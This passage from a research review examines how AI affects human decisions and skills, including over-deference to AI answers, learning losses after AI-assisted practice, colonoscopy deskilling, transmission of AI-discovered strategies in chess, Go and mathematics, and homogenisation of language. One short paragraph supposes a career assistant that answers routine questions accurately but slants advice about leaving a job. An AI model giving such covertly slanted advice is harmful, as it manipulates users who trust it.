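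The threshold is low because people were bad at these puzzles. Someone who copies every answer is right exactly as often as the AI, so blind copying pays as soon as the AI is more accurate than the person, which here means above 46%. The actual threshold was lower still, partly because people rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. The same calculation for the third experiment shows how much the threshold depends on the person's own accuracy:

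| Group | Accuracy without AI | With AI that is right | With AI that is wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The unaided figures for the third experiment come from one puzzle per person, so its thresholds are approximate. The pattern still makes sense. A tax lawyer who is right 98% of the time would need an extremely accurate AI, or some skill at spotting its mistakes, for its answers to improve hers.

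Shaw and Nave had to instruct GPT-4o to fail half the time, and chatbots in ordinary use do far better than that on questions of this kind. If average accuracy were all that mattered, most people would do well to defer to them on most such questions.

### When deference is still costly

An average counts every answer equally, but some errors matter much more than others. Suppose Dana saves five minutes on each of 200 answers and misses one error. She has done well if the error is a wrong word in an email, but not if it is the wrong dose of a child's medicine. Professional training doesn't remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews medical research in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed erroneous advice from a model.

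Errors also matter more when many people share them. Suppose a million people each get a question wrong 5% of the time, independently. About 50,000 will be wrong, and most of them will know someone who can correct them. If they instead all ask one model that gives everyone the same answer and is wrong on 1% of questions, the average error rate is lower. But on one question in a hundred, everyone is wrong, and asking a colleague won't help because they got the same answer from the same model.

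A good record on ordinary questions is also weak evidence that an adviser with its own aims is reliable. The recruitment agency's "career assistant" could answer accurately about pensions and notice periods but give slanted advice only when someone asks whether to leave a job. Checking a sample of its answers would probably miss this, and the accurate answers would make people trust the slanted ones.

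Finally, the AI may not have all the relevant information. In a trial that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with access to it scored 76%, and doctors without it scored 74%. These doctors apparently deferred too little, so surrender is not universal. But the trial used written cases, in which someone had already gathered and selected the facts. A doctor with a real patient has to work out what to ask, and a patient typing symptoms into a chatbot may leave out an important one.

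### Practising with an AI and then working without it

People learn by working on problems, so getting the right answer from an AI can also leave them less able to find answers themselves later. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this in high school mathematics in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a Turkish school took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. Some students practised with only their notes and textbooks. Others also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not the answer.

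KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on a later test that everyone took unaided. Students with GPT Tutor, which gave hints, solved 127% more practice problems but did only about as well on the test as students without AI.

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. They ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans. In each, some people practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, where it already had the solution to each problem. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone.

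| Task | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping could then have been due to chance.

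Liu and colleagues interpret the skipping as a loss of persistence. They suggest that quick answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels harder. But pay didn't depend on right answers, and some people may have skipped because they were annoyed to lose the AI. The researchers also tested everyone immediately, so it is unknown whether the effect lasts even a day.

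In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied learning at work by giving 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the entire solution. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). The largest gap was on debugging, probably because people without AI had met more errors and had to fix them. The AI group was not significantly faster, as some people spent up to 11 minutes on their questions to the assistant. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

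These experiments are short, but records of ordinary study cover much longer periods. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders.

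On a related placement test, students also got faster at word problems, but only when unsupervised. In supervised sessions, the odds of a right answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which would take a student who used to get 60% right down to about 53%. In unsupervised sessions, the odds rose by 85%. A change in the curriculum or in the students is unlikely to produce opposite results depending on supervision, so AI use is the most likely explanation.

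The size of the loss is much less certain than its direction. The estimate comes from 6,698 answers, and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The records also don't show which students used AI, so nobody can check whether the heaviest users forgot the most. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments can measure learning but only in small groups, while usage records cover millions of people but rarely measure learning. The paper holds that current evidence doesn't prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. The ALEKS data make that erosion more plausible, at least for college mathematics.

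### Skills that people already have

Experts might lose a skill they stop using. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors before and after their clinics began routinely using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. According to Sánchez, across 1,443 examinations done without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% before the system was introduced and 22.4% after. The study had no randomized control group, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

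*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI, while they had it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
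|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had the AI was statistically significant. After adjustment for differences between patients, these doctors returned to their starting level once they no longer had the AI.

The Norwegian study was large enough for its confidence intervals to narrowly exclude a fall as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of detection by about 0.73. The intervals for the change in odds from before to after run from 0.79 to 1.34 for inexperienced doctors and from 0.76 to 1.12 for experienced ones. However, the two studies counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors also aimed for only about 100 examinations each with the AI, so longer use might still do harm.

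AI may even help doctors learn colonoscopy. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of only six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better. But computer-aided detection only marks spots on a screen, so the doctor still examines the bowel throughout, whereas a chatbot can take over a whole task. Results from colonoscopy may therefore understate the effect on the skills of a programmer who stops writing code.

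### Designs that keep people learning

How people use an AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had the assistant and found six patterns:

| What the person did | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
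| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so more curious or capable people may have asked better questions. Self-selection also affects a similar result from the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues. People who said they had used the AI mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for the control group. But people who had the AI and ignored it solved 89%, which suggests that stronger participants felt less need for it.

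Experiments that assign participants a design, such as GPT Tutor and *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, avoid this problem. The second experiment had 274 participants. Those who saw ChatGPT's worked solutions to mathematics problems improved by 17%, compared with about 2% for those who got no help. Their improvement was not significantly different from that of participants who saw solutions written by human tutors. A full solution can evidently teach people who stop to study it.

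*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI designs by having 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code. The rest used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines, so students had to write the code themselves. The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. Novices with the agent produced code as good as the experts' but understood it less.

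Everyone then had to add features using only the limited chatbot. The agent's users did slightly better because they started from better code, but they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage. Students preferred the agent because it was quick and easy, even though they reported understanding their code less well. A school can require a tutor that gives hints, but adults who choose for themselves will probably pick the faster tool.

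## How people learn ideas that AI systems discovered

The students and programmers in these experiments were learning things that other people already knew, but an AI system can also discover something new. People may then just use the result, or they may learn the idea behind it well enough to apply it without the system and teach it to others.

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for an idea discovered by AI to last among people. It must be hard for people to find, or they would have found it without AI. It must be easy enough to learn and pass on. It must also be visibly better than what people already do, so that they choose to copy it. In an earlier experiment by the same group, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human–Machine Cultural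 Evolution*, people imitated an unintuitive AI solution that worked better than their own, but the solution did not last because the people who learned after them did not adopt it.

### A strategy that outlasted the machines

For the 2026 experiment, 1,155 people played a game on networks of 12 points joined by links. Following a link earned or cost points, from −50 to +400, and a player had ten moves to collect as many as possible. At first the player saw only the links leading out of the starting point. A cautious player could keep taking links worth 200. The links worth 400 were out of reach until the player had accepted at least three losses of 50. The best possible scores were:

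- cautious strategy: 10 × 200 = 2,000
- early losses: 3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

People tend to avoid losses, so they rarely explore far enough to find the links worth 400. The machine players were small neural networks that learned by trial and error on 1,000 practice networks. Their training took about five minutes. They also settled on the cautious strategy at first, but kept exploring and found the better one.

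Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation and none after that. Each player in the later generations went through four steps:

1. The player tried two networks alone.
2. The player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which of them were machines.
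3. On each of four networks, the player watched the chosen player's moves, repeated them and then tried the same network alone.
4. The player solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from these solutions.

Because the networks in the last step were new, memorising a route was no help.

Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one found the best strategy, and four others later learned it. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first people who could choose a teacher chose a machine. All 15 of these populations picked up the strategy, and nine still had it in the last generation. The mixed populations led the human-only ones by about 405 points in the generation that learned directly from machines and by about 229 points three generations later. Both estimates are imprecise, but the lead probably shrank. Brinkmann and colleagues classified populations by the scores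 of their top performers, so other players in a population that kept the strategy may have gone on playing cautiously.

Small groups can lose a good idea through bad luck. Suppose each learner has a 10% chance of picking up a difficult idea from someone who knows it. The chance that nobody in the next generation picks it up is:

- with 8 learners: 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%
- with 80 learners: 0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.02%

Real communities are much larger than eight people, so they may keep ideas that would vanish in this experiment. But the experiment also made success unusually easy to see. In computer simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, good strategies failed to spread when scores were noisy or learners gave them too little weight. Dana, the accountant, would have trouble judging a new strategy for planning a career, because she has only one career and would see the result years later.

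The researchers designed the game to meet all three conditions. In pilot versions, people either found the strategy without help or couldn't learn it at all. The experiment therefore shows that people can adopt a machine's discovery under these conditions, but not how often real discoveries meet them.

### Why it matters that people could explain the strategy

Players also described their strategy in writing. In the mixed populations, roughly 30% to 50% of people in each later generation wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. Almost nobody in the human-only populations did, except in the one that had found this strategy. The three people who coded the answers did not know which population each answer came from.

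A player could score well just by forming a habit of clicking on −50 whenever it appeared. But someone who can state the strategy can also question it, explain it to a friend without a demonstration and combine it with other thoughts. This is close to Shea's description of concepts as recombinable elements of deliberate thought. The players had to find their own words for the strategy, because they were not shown the descriptions that earlier generations wrote.

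Still, mentioning losses is weak evidence of understanding, and nobody tested whether the players could use the idea in a different kind of problem. The idea is also old, and familiar to anyone who has paid for a training course in the hope of a better job. The players probably learned to apply a concept they already had to a situation where they would instinctively have done the opposite.

### Chess concepts from inside AlphaZero

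Chess is a harder test, because experts have collected and named its ideas for centuries. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's neural network for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

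The network represents each chess position as a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction, v, which is a list of weights, one for each activation. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

To find such directions, they used the way AlphaZero looks ahead. From a given position it examines many possible sequences of moves and prefers one. The researchers compared this preferred sequence with worse ones and looked for weights that satisfied:

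v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ stands for the activations at step t of the preferred sequence, and z⁻ₜ for those at the same step of a worse one. The concept must be at least as strong at each step of the plan AlphaZero chose as at the same step of the plan it rejected. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The method favours solutions in which most weights are zero, to remove irrelevant information. The researchers used only positions where AlphaZero and a somewhat weaker version disagreed on the best move, because these positions were likely to involve ideas it had learned late.

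Two filters then removed most of the candidates:

- Teachability: the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves for a concept, trained it on examples and tested it on new ones. They compared the result with training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of candidates.
- Novelty: they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

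Out of every 1,000 candidates, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both. Many candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only a single position, so the 97.6% that fail the first filter doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's ideas are too deep to teach.

The four grandmasters, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts in the table are calculated from the reported percentages and the number of puzzles each player saw.

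| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Reported gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 42 |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) | 25 |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) | 16 |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) | 6 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, though one of them improved by only one puzzle. If every puzzle were an independent test, chance would produce a gap this large only a few times in a hundred. But the answers came from only four people, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier.

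The more serious weakness is that no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero positions for comparison, although the study included this comparison for the earlier version of the program. The players may have learned specific concepts, or just got used to AlphaZero's general style, such as its willingness to give up pieces for space. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), is worded slightly more cautiously and says the results "suggest" an improvement.

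Results also differed by concept. On one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles before the lesson and in two of four afterwards. On another, a player found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in a later one. Players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another move, so they may have understood an idea without trusting it enough to play it.

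Unlike the strategy in the network game, these concepts are hard to put into words. In one example, most players would keep attacking an exposed king, but AlphaZero withdraws its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that such labels oversimplify. The grandmasters had to learn from examples, which probably works best for people who already know a lot about chess.

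### What happened to Go after AlphaGo

Go players have been learning from AI for about a decade, without researchers choosing the ideas for them. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. In the second game, it played its 37th move on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make that type of move only on the third or fourth. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would choose that move. David Silver of DeepMind recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that players first suspected the person placing the stones had made a mistake, but now consider the move reasonable. AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games, rediscovered the standard corner sequences and then replaced some with its own, which top players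 now study.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a Go program to evaluate more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman AI arrived. Moves that nobody had played before became more common and more strongly associated with good decisions. AI may have encouraged players to experiment, but a move copied from a program also counts as new the first time a professional plays it.

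The review *Computers and chess masters* cites research in which the quality of Go players' decisions stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free AI program for Go became available. Decision quality then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with larger gains among younger players. The timing suggests that players needed more than a famous match to learn from. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to such software, did not improve significantly. This comparison makes it much more likely that AI caused the improvement, although it doesn't show how much the players understood and how much they memorised.

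*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) found a smaller effect. In 118,348 games between humans from 1600 to 2024, AI disrupted the distribution of opening moves only modestly and briefly. The findings are compatible because Beheim measured which openings people play, not how well they play the whole game. AlphaGo Zero had also rediscovered many human patterns by itself, which makes the small change in openings less surprising.

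### How mathematicians digest a machine's result

In mathematics, a result can be certain before anyone understands why it is true. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take in several numbers and return just as many, using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be reversed near a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed.

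On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture found with the company's Claude Fable model. It is a map with three inputs whose Jacobian determinant is always −2, but it has no inverse because it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the counterexample by computer the same day, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

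The formula itself explains very little. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it looks like "a massive miracle". For a map of this degree, as many as 1,329 of the determinant's coefficients must cancel to make it constant, but the map has only 360 adjustable coefficients. (Tao's post gives 1,299 and 120; the second figure covers only one of the map's three formulas.) Other mathematicians had already explained the example geometrically, and Tao rebuilt it with as little specialised algebra as possible.

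The explanation starts with multiplication. Take a linear expression such as x − 1, multiply it by a quadratic one, and the result is a cubic. But different pairs can give the same cubic:

- (x − 1)(x² − 5x + 6) = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6
- (x − 2)(x² − 4x + 3) = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6
- (x − 3)(x² − 3x + 2) = x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6

The cubic equals zero at 1, 2 and 3, and any of these roots could have come from the linear factor, so multiplication can't be reversed overall. It can be reversed locally if the two factors have no root in common and their scale is fixed. A slight change to the factors moves the roots only slightly, so someone who knows roughly where the linear factor's root was can still pick it out.

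This already has the two properties that a counterexample needs, but it involves too many dimensions and its inputs do not form an ordinary flat space. In the last step, Tao keeps only the pairs whose product has one particular coefficient equal to 1. These pairs match ordinary three-dimensional space exactly. Tao can verify this by calculation but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

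Unlike someone who has only the formula, a reader who follows this explanation knows why the map has no inverse and can try the same construction elsewhere. Claude Fable may have found the map another way, though. Schut and colleagues took their concepts from inside AlphaZero, whereas mathematicians may have developed this one themselves after an AI showed them where to look. AI also helped people understand the result, since Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations.

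Some results may be harder to understand. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* points out that a counterexample is a single object, while a proof needs an argument that covers every case. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, worry about "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal check but give little insight into the surrounding mathematics. Human authors usually leave hints about why an argument works and where else it might apply, but training a system only to be correct does not particularly encourage it to include them.

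### Discoveries that people can use but not learn

Brinkmann and colleagues give AlphaFold as an example of a discovery that people have not been able to absorb. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than people can. Biologists can use its predictions, but it has not given them a new intuition for how proteins fold, the way AlphaGo gave Go players a new feel for certain moves. If every copy of AlphaFold disappeared, its past predictions would still be useful, but nobody could make new ones in the same way. Brinkmann and colleagues add that biologists have not gained this intuition "yet", and better tools for explaining AI systems could change that.

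Optimists hold that machine discoveries expand what people can think. Thomas Eisenmann, a lead author on the network experiment, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (2026) that comprehensible discoveries can help people develop new skills and preserve them. The experiment supports this directly, because the strategy survived for generations after the machines were gone. Go supports it less directly, because players still have their programs.

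The pessimistic view is that the most valuable discoveries will be too hard for people to learn, which would leave them dependent on machines. Brinkmann and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems trained on one another's output will pass on strategies that people can't follow, so that human and machine cultures diverge. The evidence so far can't show how likely this is, because the network game, the chess study and the Jacobian example all involve ideas that were at least partly learnable, and in the first two the researchers selected for learnability.

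People can sometimes rely on discoveries they don't understand without serious loss. Most people can't explain how their medicines work but are better off taking them. The risk depends largely on whether anyone can check the results. Biologists can test a predicted protein shape in the laboratory, and a computer can check a formal proof that no person understands. A strategy for running an economy would be much harder to test, and people who could neither understand nor check it would have to trust it.

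In the network game, 87% of people copied the highest scorer available, which worked because the score measured exactly what they wanted. If a score left out something that mattered, copying the highest scorer would spread strategies that score well but aren't actually good. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people may have avoided some strategies for good ethical reasons, not because they failed to think of them.

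For now, most AI systems in education and research don't offer ideas that are alien to human culture, according to Brinkmann and colleagues. A chatbot that teaches Dana about sunk costs is passing on a concept that economists already had. Mathematics may be changing faster. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, cites OpenAI's August 2026 announcement that its AI had solved ten long-open problems for roughly $2,000 each. Collas argues that the main product of mathematics has always been human understanding, rather than theorems. Each reader has to rebuild that understanding, and the work of reading, connecting and teaching results takes years and has little direct funding. If machines produce results faster than experts can explain them, people may use even learnable ideas without understanding them.

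## How AI text changes shared language and the variety of ideas

Unlike the grandmasters and mathematicians who set out to learn from a machine, most people who pick something up from a chatbot do so without trying. What they pick up is usually small, such as a word or a way of framing a question. But if a million people borrow phrases from the same model, rather than each from a different friend, their language may become more alike. Researchers call this loss of variety, in language or in ideas, homogenization.

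### How a model's phrase becomes a standard

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) uses the term "recursive semantic normalization" for the process by which a model's text enters ordinary practice and, through repeated use, helps settle how a community expresses things. It divides the process into four stages. A hypothetical example is a school where teachers use a chatbot to draft comments on essays.

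1. Generation: the chatbot proposes "shows a nuanced understanding". A phrase that models never propose cannot spread in this way, so developers have some influence before any teacher makes a choice.
2. Selection: a teacher compares the phrase with her own standards and prefers it to "really gets the book".
3. Uptake: she puts it in a student's report. If she later writes it without the chatbot, that is uptake too.
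4. Persistence: the school copies the phrase into its marking guide, and teachers who have never opened a chatbot start using it.

By then the phrase may be a norm as well as a habit. Liapis and Panagopoulos look for three signs of a norm: people correct others for not using the phrase, they expect one another to use it, or an official document prescribes it. Students who lose marks for lacking "nuance" will learn to write whatever their teachers count as nuance.

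The model's influence is the difference between the language people use and the language they would have used without the model. A small yearly influence can add up. If model phrases replace 5% of the school's stock of comments each year and stay there, they will make up 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of it after ten years.

This is a theory, and Liapis and Panagopoulos also describe what would count as evidence for it. They sort the evidence into levels that rise from words, to set phrases and genre templates, to framings and arguments, and then to concepts. Changes at the higher levels matter more and are harder to observe.

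### Words: the rise and fall of "delve"

LLMs have changed written vocabulary. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an estimate that LLMs processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024. But a scientist can paste in a paragraph containing "delve" without adopting the word. Unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have adopted it, because they have to come up with the words themselves.

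Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues had GPT models edit thousands of older texts to see which words the models favoured (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, 2024, since enlarged). "Delve" ranked at or near the top. They then transcribed podcasts and kept 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) that software classified as spontaneous conversation. They calculated the share of each month's episodes that contained each word.

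To estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT, the researchers built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other words that the models neither overuse nor underuse. For "delve", they chose the mix so that its frequency matched the word's own frequency before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Any later gap between "delve" and the mix is the estimated effect.

| Podcasts | "Delve" against its control, 13 to 18 months after release | In the last six months of data (to April 2026) |
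|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All categories | +9% | −35% |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology, while sports podcasts showed a slight fall. Words other than "delve" were also affected. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so, and only two clearly declined. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common than their controls.

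Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a smaller shift in 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, split evenly between the years before and after 2022. Twenty words associated with AI rose by about 23% as a group. A comparison group of 87 synonyms, such as "explore" for "delve", rose by about 3%, which could be due to chance. But "realm" and "crucial", both supposedly typical of AI, became significantly rarer, and "align" may have risen because guests were discussing AI alignment. "Delve" rose from about once in 20 episodes to once in 14, but the word is too rare for that rise to be statistically significant.

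Anderson and colleagues leave open the possibility that these words were becoming popular anyway, since many were already rising in written English before ChatGPT, and the models may have picked up and amplified that trend. Yakura and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in each of 28 earlier months. Use of the favoured words accelerated at the real release date but showed essentially no acceleration at any of the false ones. An existing trend is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

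Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. For each object, the chatbot used one of two ordinary words, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. Because the words were assigned at random, a trend in the language can't explain the result. People copy human partners to a similar extent. The experiment covered only a few minutes, so the podcasts are the only evidence here that the effect lasts.

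Use of "delve" began to fall around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free and people started mocking the word as a sign of AI text. Later GPT models also used it less. Both what models generated and what people selected had therefore changed, and it is hard to say which mattered more. Either way, a population can quickly drop a model's habit once people notice it, though few people would notice a habit as ordinary as "mug".

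### Style and content

Most of the evidence on the variety of ideas comes from single writing sessions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories and offered some of them ideas from an LLM. Six hundred readers evaluated the 293 stories and rated those with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But these stories were also more similar to one another than the unaided ones, which someone reading only one story could not notice. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using AI while the public gets a narrower range of stories.

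Convergence can also favour one culture over another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote alone and others with suggestions from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

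The researchers measured similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. The AI's suggestions moved Indian essays towards the Americans' unaided style more than they moved American essays towards the Indians'. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the emails, which had no national dishes or festivals to reveal the country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

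In one unaided essay about Diwali, the writer described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. An essay written with AI suggestions called the festival a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which is accurate but could equally describe Christmas. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the convergence, because the suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

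The similarity scores are less certain than the reported significance tests imply, because the tests treat every pair of essays as independent evidence even though each essay appears in dozens of pairs. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that such scores respond to text length, but this is unlikely to matter here because all the groups wrote essays of similar length. A bigger limitation is that the AI supplied 53% of the text in the average Indian essay, and essays with so much text from one source will resemble one another. Agarwal and colleagues did not ask people to write again without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether their own style had changed.

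Texts can become more alike in wording without becoming more alike in ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) found that code submitted to contests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, had become more alike in its literal wording, but found no evidence that contestants' approaches had converged. Similarly, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that style became more uniform across 880,000 texts while the core content stayed the same. Contestants have an unusual reason to depart from an AI model's first idea, because they can see from their scores when another approach works better. Essayists and storytellers get no such score, so their ideas may be more likely to converge.

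Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review the wider research in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* and are more worried. They argue that predicting the next piece of text favours common expressions over rare ones, and that post-training on human ratings narrows the range further. The resulting average is skewed towards the views of well-off, English-speaking people. They conclude that the documented harms outweigh the documented successes in preserving variety.

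Much of this research, though, compares text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, as *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out. For example, *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a finding that human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. This finding is a good guide to what would happen if everyone had GPT-4 write their essays, but not to what happens when people edit, reject and add to its suggestions.

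### Concepts: a hypothesis without evidence

Liapis and Panagopoulos's table of evidence lists "None yet; hypothesis" for changes in a community's concepts. Writing assistants can shift attitudes, and players can learn a machine's strategy, but neither result shows that a population has begun to categorize things differently.

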